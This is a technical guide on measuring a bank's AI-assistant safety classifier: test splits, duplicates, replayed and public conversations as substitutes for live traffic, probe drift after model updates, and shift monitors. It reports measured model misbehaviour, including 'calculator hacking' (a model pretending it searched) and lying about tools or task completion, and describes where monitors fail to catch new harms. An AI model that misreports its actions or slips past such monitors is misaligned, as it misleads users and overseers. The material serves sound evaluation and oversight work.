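Once people have labelled the classifier's misses, its engineer will want to train on them. The bank should therefore decide in advance which exchanges are for development and which are for testing, keeping all of each customer's exchanges in the same set. In face recognition, *Contamination at the Operating Point* reports that sharing people between training and test data inflated accuracy at strict thresholds by an order of magnitude. A text classifier may depend less on identity, but a fraudster who sends 20 similar messages creates the same kind of overlap if those messages are split between the two sets.

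The bank can assign each account permanently to development or testing, keeping together any accounts it knows one person controls. It should also test only on exchanges from after the last development date. Otherwise the classifier could learn a particular scam from some customers' messages in March and then be tested on the same scam in other customers' messages from that month. Following both rules means discarding the test accounts' earlier exchanges and the development accounts' later ones, but the test then measures how the classifier handles new people at a later time, as it will have to after launch.

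The sample should also cover more than one day. HateDay sampled tweets from a single 24-hour period, which was enough to show that classifiers do badly on ordinary tweets, but an election or a terrorist attack the next day could have changed what people posted.

Repeat senders can also widen the margin of error. The 240,000 tweets in the audit's random samples for the eight languages came from about 215,000 users, and allowing for repeat posters made little difference to the results. A bank has fewer customers, and a few people are often responsible for the fraud. If the 40 harmful exchanges in the middle band came from five accounts, the interval of 280 to 510 would be much too narrow.

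### Duplicates

Fraudsters often paste the same script into many conversations, so the same exchange can appear in both the training data and the test set. When it does, the bank should delete the training copy, because deleting the test copy would make the test set less representative of live traffic.

How to count copies within the test set depends on what the bank wants to measure. Suppose that 200 of the 300 harmful exchanges that the classifier caught are copies of one script, while the 380 that it missed are all different. Counting every exchange gives a recall of 44%, which is the share of harmful traffic that the classifier catches. Counting each distinct message once gives 21% (101 out of 481), which is the share of different harmful messages that it recognises. The bank can report both if it labels one copy and records how many exchanges contained it. Among published samples, HateDay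 left out retweets, so it describes what people wrote, while Pinterest weights each item by its views, so its figures describe what people saw.

### What to record

Dobi and colleagues store each sampled item's weight along with the versions of the policy, the prompt and the labelling model. The bank should also store each exchange's date, account group, score band, individual labels and final label. Harm is about 50 times as common in the corpus of 10,500 exchanges as in the traffic, so the sampling probabilities are needed to estimate rates in the traffic from the corpus.

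The sampling probabilities let the bank reuse the corpus to test a different classifier without any new labels. Suppose a new one flags 270 of the 300 harmful exchanges in the top band and 30 of the 40 in the middle band. Its estimated recall is $(270 + 30 \times 9.5)/680$, or 82%. The estimate of its false positive rate would be less reliable, because each labelled harmless exchange that it flags in the lowest band counts as 110 false alarms. The bank should therefore label a sample of the exchanges that only the new classifier flags, and update the sampling probabilities to include this extra chance of selection.

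### Test sets made from a guardrail's mistakes

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a commercial guardrail that the security company Sangfor updates with a system called SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails). For each of six new threats, the developers built a test set from harmful traffic that the guardrail had let through, harmless traffic that it had wrongly flagged and, where needed, difficult harmless items that their defensive team wrote. These test sets draw on live traffic but have no sampling probabilities.

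The six sets have 5,231 harmful items and 4,288 harmless ones. On the gambling set, which has 357 harmful items and 399 harmless ones, the March version of the guardrail had a recall of 43% and a false positive rate of 18%. The version trained on gambling examples had a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1.5%.

This is good evidence that the update fixed a real weakness, because customers sent the harmful items. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. Choosing items that the deployed version got wrong lowers its score, and almost any different classifier would do better on them. The sets can't consist entirely of such mistakes, because the version just before the gambling update had an F1 of 60% on the gambling set, and it would have scored zero if it had missed every harmful item. But the developers do not say how many items came from elsewhere.

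Some of the harmless items are past false alarms and others are deliberately difficult, so the false positive rate of 1.5% is probably much higher than the rate on ordinary traffic. It could also be too low for kinds of harmless message that neither the guardrail nor the defensive team had found. Shire and Kim's experiment showed that results for real and written items need to be reported separately. The developers say the written items are few but do not give a number for any set.

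F1 scores from different sets are not comparable either, because the share of harmful items ranges from 45% to 70%. A guardrail that flagged everything would have an F1 of 64% on the gambling set and 82% on the set about dangerous safety advice, which has only 56 harmless items. For this reason, *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026), a study of matching company names, reports recall instead of F1 for each group of pairs. The same choice would suit Sangfor's sets.

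An operator who wants both kinds of evidence can keep two collections. A weighted sample of all traffic would be used to estimate error rates, while past mistakes and written items would serve as a regression test for each new version. Recording each item's source would keep the two collections from getting mixed up.

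## Can replayed, public or older conversations stand in for live traffic?

The bank can label and store only the conversations it has permission to keep. Some customers will not have agreed, and the bank may have to delete other conversations before anyone labels them. A bank that has not launched its assistant has no traffic, and outside researchers rarely get access to anyone's, so banks and researchers all need a substitute for live traffic.

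### Traffic that a developer cannot use

Even a large developer can study only part of its own traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI improve its models with their data. It excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex and the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. It also excluded conversations with file attachments, which the study's software could not process.

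Harmful messages may be more common in the traffic that is left out, since someone planning a fraud has a reason to refuse consent or use a temporary chat. Suppose that consenting customers send 60% of the bank's messages and that 0.1% of those are harmful, compared with 0.3% of everyone else's. Overall, 0.18% of messages are harmful, but a sample of consenting customers would give 0.1%, however large it was. If its privacy rules allow, the bank could record the classifier's verdicts for all customers without keeping their messages. A higher flag rate among those who refused consent would suggest that the sample is unrepresentative.

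Retention limits cause a similar problem. The profile *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says OpenAI keeps API abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and that approved customers can arrange for no retention. A labelling project that takes three months would outlast such logs. Removing names and account numbers also prevents the bank from keeping each customer's exchanges on one side of a split. Replacing each account number with a random code would solve this, although the codes need protection too.

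### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which uses conversations with an old model to forecast how a new one will behave. It has five steps:

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each message and everything before it, and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close to the real product as possible.
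3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A language model grades the replies under fixed instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. The share it marks as bad is the forecast.
5. After launch, the same grader marks the new model's replies to real users, and the team compares the two rates.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They compared it with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They checked whether each method correctly predicted a rise or fall in the real rate of each of nine kinds of disallowed content at three launches.

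| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation correct | Difficult prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

The simulation's advantage comes entirely from the large changes. Those matter most, but a developer doesn't know before a launch which changes will be large, and so can't expect a new forecast to be right 92% of the time. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 74% and the difficult prompts in 59%. The difficult prompts were wrong on six large changes. Three of these concerned extremism, where the prompts drew no unsafe replies from any of the models and so could not predict a change in either direction.

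For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored no better on average than assuming that rates would stay the same as GPT-5.2's (p = 0.66). It was closer to the real rate in 11 of 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 with large changes but only 3 of the other 9.

Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

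To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again. Since these conversations weren't from an older model, any difference from GPT-5.4's real rate came mainly from the simulated conditions. Those conditions caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the production system, the worst estimate would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Conversations from the previous model were therefore a fairly good substitute, although these launches were only months apart.

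Agents are harder to replay because their work depends on files and online services that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, the team had a language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. Another model, asked to tell real runs from simulated ones, mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the imitating model could consult the original run, the code and past tool responses. Guessing would give 50%. OpenAI has continued to use the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

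### What a classifier's developer can borrow

These results concern a chatbot's behaviour, not a classifier's accuracy. The same grader produces both the forecast and the measured rate, so its mistakes can cancel out. If it misses half of all bad replies before and after launch, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 may match the measured rate while the true rate is 20 per 100,000. A forecast that matches the measured rate is therefore no evidence that the grader has high recall.

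The method can still supply realistic items for people to label. A classifier that reads only customers' messages doesn't need it, because the bank can run the classifier directly on stored messages. A classifier that reads replies needs it when the bank changes the assistant's model, because the stored replies come from the old model. The new model can answer the stored messages, and people can label a weighted sample of its replies before any customer sees one. The bank can also fill the gap left by messages that the old classifier blocked, by having the assistant answer them without sending the answers to anyone.

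The bank should first check the simulation on the current model by comparing the classifier's flag rate on regenerated replies with its rate on real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.2 in a similar check of misbehaviour rates. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation. The bank should therefore keep the version of the simulation that produced a forecast until it has compared that forecast with live traffic.

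Replayed conversations also resemble real use much more closely than conventional tests do. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations and tasks came from a test. It answered yes for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of items in each group of conventional tests. Its reasoning relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, that a classifier could also respond to.

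Replay can't supply enough examples of very rare harms. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a million replayed conversations have about a 10% chance of including at least one case. Written scenarios and red-teaming are still necessary for such rare harms.

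### Public conversations

Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when its creators offered free access to ChatGPT's models to people who agreed to publication. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. They used a language model to grade the replies in 19 categories, then compared the results with rates in OpenAI's own traffic.

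The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. A predicted rate of 10 per 100,000 could therefore mean a real rate from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. The predictions are accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but not to decide how many reviewers to hire.

Part of the correlation is easy to achieve because the rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so even predicting that extremist replies are rarer than made-up facts raises it. Ranking the models within a single category is harder, and the average rank correlation there was 0.57. In a related test of three models, Williams and colleagues found that predictions based on WildChat picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those predictions were off by an average factor of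 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent OpenAI conversations.

WildChat's predictions were much worse in six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools or about having finished a task. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, so they don't resemble an agent's work much. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across the eight misalignment categories, which include all six. They presumably calculated the two figures differently, and a few categories with almost no cases may have produced enormous ratios. The predictions for agents are clearly worse, but the factor of 37 doesn't reliably measure the difference.

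WildChat is probably more useful for testing a classifier's false positives than its recall. People knew their conversations would become public, so anyone planning a crime had good reason to stay away. Anthropic's thresholds carried over only roughly from WildChat to live traffic, and those results concerned flag rates rather than recall. Sheahan and Carroll's study does not test a classifier's recall either. The bank would also find few messages about its own products in WildChat. Old typed conversations between customers and staff might be a better substitute, if the customers agreed to that use.

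### How stored conversations go out of date

Traffic can change even while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that weekly rates of misbehaviour typically varied more during one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next. Some of that variation may have come from OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions. The team had sampled conversations from long periods to cover seasonal changes, but concluded that the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

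A classifier's score for a stored message can also change. When the main model changes, a probe reads different activations for the same text. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes on open models with up to 9 billion parameters and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then updated the model without changing the probe or the threshold. Two updates of Mistral 7B had opposite effects:

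| | Raw model to chat model | Chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1.01% → 15.12% | About 1% → under 0.1% |
| Recall | 40% → 79% | 74% → 37% |
| AUC | 0.917 → 0.911 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

If every score rises by the same amount, AUC stays the same but more items cross the threshold. Suppose the harmless scores are normally distributed and the threshold flags 1% of them, which puts it 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If all the scores rise by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and about 15% of harmless items exceed it. In the actual updates, the spread of the scores often changed too.

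The study's first group of tests mostly covered updates that turned a raw model into a chat model, and the false positive rate at least doubled in 8 of the 9 tests. The second group mostly covered updates to chat models, and the rate doubled in 2 of 9 tests and fell by more than half in one. An operator is more likely to encounter updates like those in the second group. But the groups also differed in data and prompt format, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in results.

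An operator can find most of these failures by running stored harmless prompts through the updated system and counting the flags. In 156 tests at different layers of the models, this method caught 93.6% of the cases where the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, while a check based on AUC caught 1.9%. Counting flags raised a false alarm in 11.4% of the other cases.

Setting a new threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts returned the false positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests in the first group. This needed no new labels, but it did not guarantee the old recall. For Mistral's change from raw to chat model, recall was 35% with the new threshold, compared with 40% before the update. The bank therefore also needs labelled harmful messages to check recall, and its harmless messages have to resemble those on which it set the original threshold.

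### Detecting a change without labels

Labels take time, so an operator may want an earlier warning that traffic has changed. In Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, a monitor compares the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x)\right|,$$

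where $F(x)$ is the share of scores at or below $x$. The monitor raises an alarm when $D$, the largest gap between the two distributions, exceeds a limit.

The monitor detected 86.8% of 800 simulated changes, on average about 40 messages after the change when it used the latest 100 scores. But the changed traffic consisted mostly of harmful prompts, while the reference traffic was harmless. A new scam that appeared in a few messages per thousand would be much harder to detect. On varied production traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as common unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on representative traffic.

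An alarm from this monitor means the scores have changed, not that accuracy has fallen. A holiday could shift the scores by changing what customers ask about, without causing any errors. Conversely, a new scam could get the same low scores as ordinary messages and leave the score distribution unchanged. The flag rate has the same weakness.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, try to detect likely errors more directly. They train one probe on messages that the classifier passed and another on messages that it blocked. Each probe uses the classifier's internal state to estimate the chance that the verdict is wrong under the operator's policy. The monitor raises an alarm if likely errors become more common among either passed or blocked messages.

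The monitor was tested on recorded traffic to which one unfamiliar category of harm was gradually added. It raised an alarm in all 100 runs, when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of the traffic, but it also raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs without a change. A simpler monitor that compared score distributions detected the change in all 100 runs, at a median of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms.

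A share of 11.5% is far above the prevalence of most serious harms. The classifier missed about 10% to 41% of the added items, depending on the category, so at that share missed harm would make up roughly 1% to 5% of all traffic. The fraud in the bank's earlier example made up 0.1% of traffic and might never have triggered an alarm. Monitors of this kind suit sudden, large changes, so the bank still needs a regular labelled sample to find small ones.

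Repairing a probe after an alarm also requires labels. Sandoval and Topcu updated the probes with a median of 600 labels per episode and met their standard for recall and false positives in 79 of 100 episodes. The median gain in recall among those 79 was only 1.4 points, so in many of those episodes the existing probes were already good enough, or nearly so.

### Blocking changes later traffic

Once a classifier starts blocking messages, it changes the traffic its operator later samples. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 harmful messages in a month and the classifier blocks 800 of them. Half of the people it blocked give up, while those it missed carry on. The next month, the bank receives 600 harmful messages and the classifier blocks 400. Its recall has fallen from 80% to 67%, even though the classifier has not changed.

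Some blocked users retry their prompts on another model in the same product. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI made it easy for ChatGPT and Codex users to do this on less capable models. The same request could then appear twice in the logs, once as a block and once as an ordinary conversation with another model. If an operator samples only the new model's completed conversations, it misses both the harmful requests that the classifier stopped and the harmless ones that it wrongly blocked. The operator should build the bank by sampling from all incoming messages, including blocked ones, and link each retry to the original.

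For less serious harms, the bank could have the classifier record its verdicts without blocking anything on a small random share of accounts. The bank could then see what traffic looks like without the classifier's influence. This would be hard to justify for fraud against vulnerable customers.

### A fixed core and a rolling sample

The bank needs to know whether a new classifier is better than the old one and how well the current one handles current traffic. A fixed set of conversations is best for the comparison, but measuring current rates requires a recent sample. Suppose the bank labels a core set in spring and a new sample in autumn, then runs the old and new classifiers on both sets.

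| Recall | Spring core | Autumn sample |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 80% | 68% |
| New classifier | 85% | 79% |

The new classifier beats the old one by 5 points on the spring set and 11 points on the autumn set. Apart from sampling error, the old classifier's 12-point fall comes from the change in traffic. If the bank had compared only the old version's spring result (80%) with the new version's autumn result (79%), it would have concluded that a year's work had not improved the classifier.

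The core should keep the same items, policy and labels, and nobody should train on it. Keeping a test set fixed is difficult. OpenAI warns in both system cards that scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and data sets change. It also dropped two tests from the GPT-6 Astra card because recent models had saturated them. When the bank replaces its core, it should run at least one version of the classifier on both the old and new sets to connect the two series of results. If customers withdraw consent and the bank deletes their conversations, it should recalculate every version's score on the remaining items.

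For the rolling sample, the bank has to decide how many months to combine. More months provide more harmful items, but the older ones are less relevant. If the bank labels $n$ harmful items a month, recall is near $p$ and changing by $d$ a month, and the estimate averages the last $k$ months, its typical error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{kn} + \left(\frac{d(k-1)}{2}\right)^2}.$$

The first term is sampling error. The second comes from age, because the average item is $(k-1)/2$ months older than the newest ones. With a recall of 80% and 100 harmful items a month, the typical error is as follows:

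| Months combined | Recall changes by 2 points a month | Recall changes by 0.5 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 11.1 | 3.0 |

Three months would be a reasonable start in either case. The bank can estimate $d$ by running one unchanged version of the classifier on successive samples, then lengthen or shorten the period. The formula assumes that the items are independent and equally weighted, so a longer period would be better if the sample has very unequal weights or many messages from a few customers.

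Some events should prompt a check outside the monthly schedule:

- When the assistant's model changes, the bank reruns its stored harmless and harmful messages before launch, and regenerates replies if the classifier reads them.
- When the assistant gains a new tool or a new group of customers, the bank takes an extra sample from that traffic, since older conversations contain nothing like it.
- When a monitor raises an alarm, people label recent messages before anyone changes the threshold.
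- When the policy changes, people relabel the core, and the bank keeps both sets of labels so that it can still compare new results with old ones.
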